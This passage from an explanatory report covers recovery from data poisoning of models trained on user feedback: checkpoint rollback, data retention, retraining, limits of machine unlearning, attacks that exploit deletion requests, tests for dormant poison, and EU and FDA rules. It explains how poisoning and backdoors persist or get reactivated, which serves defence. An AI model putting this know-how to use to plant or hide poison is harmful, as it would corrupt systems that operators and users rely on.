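The search finds the first checkpoint in which the behaviour is visible, which may be long after the attack began. Sanderson and colleagues' experiments showed that a backdoor can be undetectable and still make later poisoning easier. Source tracing can reveal an earlier start. Suppose the behaviour first appears in a checkpoint from 40 days ago, but the suspect accounts sent their first ratings on the topic 75 days ago. The operator should then roll back to a checkpoint at least 75 days old, and preferably somewhat older, in case it missed earlier accounts.

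If the operator can't tell when the poisoning began, rolling the model back too far is usually better than not rolling it back far enough, which would redeploy a model that is still partly poisoned. Rolling back too far takes extra computing time and discards some legitimate learning, but the operator can recover much of that learning if it has kept the data. In the worst case, the operator has to return to the last checkpoint from before any training on user feedback.

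### How long to keep checkpoints and data

Suppose an operator detects an attack 90 days after the first poisoned rating and archives one checkpoint a week. The last clean checkpoint could be up to 97 days old. Retraining from it requires all the telemetry collected since, so the operator has to keep 97 days of raw data as well. The period is much longer if the operator detects the attack 90 days after the campaign ends instead.

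| When detection happens | Keep checkpoints and raw data for | If deletion continues during a 30-day investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days after the first poisoned rating | 97 days | 127 days |
| 90 days after the end of a 180-day campaign | 277 days | 307 days |

Storage isn't a serious obstacle. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 14 weekly checkpoints take up 2.8 terabytes. Keeping every checkpoint for 97 days at Cursor's pace would take about 93 terabytes. The operator should also keep at least one trusted earlier checkpoint permanently.

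Privacy rules can limit recovery. If the operator must delete raw telemetry after 30 days, it can still restore the 97-day-old checkpoint, but it can retrain only on the last 30 days of data. The model loses what it learned from legitimate data during the other 67 days.

### Retraining without the suspect sources

The operator retrains from the trusted checkpoint on the stored telemetry, leaving out the suspect accounts. This is straightforward for supervised fine-tuning and preference methods that use stored ratings. Reinforcement learning like Cursor's is harder to repeat because the stored reactions were to other versions of the model. If every cycle needed fresh reactions, repeating 90 days of learning could take another 90 days.

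Retraining also fails if too much of the poison stays in the data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) manipulated 1% of the examples in image data sets. Retraining from scratch didn't remove the damage, even when they identified and removed 80% of the manipulated examples. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) likewise warn that the unidentified poison puts the backdoor into the new model.

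This fits the earlier finding that the number of poisoned examples often matters more than their share. If an attacker planted 1,000 ratings and the operator found 800, the remaining 200 would be as many as the main *LLM Hypnosis* experiment used.

Removing whole groups of feedback is safer than removing only the ratings that look malicious. If the attack targeted one obscure software library, the operator can drop all feedback about that library since the trusted checkpoint. This removes the attacker's ratings without the operator having to identify them, and it discards little honest data because few people use the library. It doesn't work if the attacker trained the behaviour through prompts about other subjects, or attacked a topic on which the model needs current feedback.

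### Whether unlearning removes poison

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. One method, gradient ascent, reverses the training step by adjusting the weights to make the model worse at reproducing those examples. Other methods continue training on the remaining data, retrain only the last few layers, or weaken the weights that matter most to the unwanted examples.

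In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an easy version of the problem. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and allowed it up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training. The models were an image classifier and a small language model, GPT-2, with 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data poisoned. No method consistently matched retraining.

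Results depended heavily on the attack. In one test, poisoning had reduced an image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on clean data raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining, but typically failed to remove attacks on particular images. Gradient ascent reduced the same classifier's accuracy to chance. Most of the methods also scored well on a standard test of whether a model has forgotten its training examples, even though the poison still influenced the model.

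Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for these failures. Poisoned examples move a model further than the same number of ordinary examples, so their effect is harder to reverse. They also seem to move it in directions that clean data hardly affects, in which case more training on clean data wouldn't undo the change. Experiments on simple linear models supported both ideas.

Later results are mixed. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods, also found that success varied greatly with the type of attack, even when all the poison had been identified. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, had more success with models that summarise text. They looked for training examples with an unusually strong influence on the model, checked them for signs of manipulation, and applied gradient ascent to the suspicious ones. Across nine models, this removed about 85% of the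 planted behaviour with almost no loss of quality, while retraining removed all of it.

The case for accepting the remaining 15% is weak. Thota and Nilizadeh describe their method as four to six times more efficient than retraining, but in their direct comparison, unlearning took 14 minutes and retraining took 18. The difference could be larger for a bigger model.

Unlearning could be most useful when the operator has found only a little of the poison, because retraining fails in that case. In Goel and colleagues' tests, a method that weakens selected weights removed a simple backdoor when only 10% of the poisoned examples had been identified. But it significantly reduced the model's general accuracy and failed completely when the attacker had swapped labels between two classes. For now, unlearning looks like a stopgap during retraining.

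An attacker can also exploit the removal of data. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues) describes an attack that plants poison together with other examples that hide its effect. The attacker later asks the operator to delete the hiding examples, perhaps under a privacy law, and the poison takes effect. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes a related attack in which unlearning clean data strengthens the backdoor. A model therefore needs to pass the same release gate after unlearning as it does after training.

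Before deploying the recovered model, the operator should also test for dormant poison, because a model that retains some should relearn the planted behaviour more easily than a clean one. The operator can train copies of the recovered model and the trusted ancestor on the same small amount of the poisoned data and compare how quickly they learn the behaviour. If the recovered model learns it noticeably faster, the operator probably needs to roll back further or remove more data. Honest updates can also change how quickly a model learns, so the test should include a few harmless behaviours for comparison.

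### What European and American regulators require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Article 15 doesn't specify caps, tests or retention periods. It also doesn't cover most of the systems discussed so far, since spam filters and coding assistants are not usually high-risk under the Act.

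These duties don't apply yet because an amending law postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the law took effect on 27 July 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning don't require a new assessment if the provider defined them in advance and included them in the original one.

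The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices. A manufacturer can ask it to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which allows specified updates without a new application for each. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will collect data, retrain, test and deploy, and assesses the benefits and risks. An update outside the plan generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Open-ended learning from telemetry fits this system poorly, because the manufacturer must specify the changes in advance.

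The FDA's guidance on these plans addresses gradual change more directly than Article 15 does. The FDA asks the manufacturer to compare the modified device with the unmodified version and to consider the combined effect of all the planned changes. But the manufacturer does this before the first update, so it can't account for what an attacker later adds to the data.
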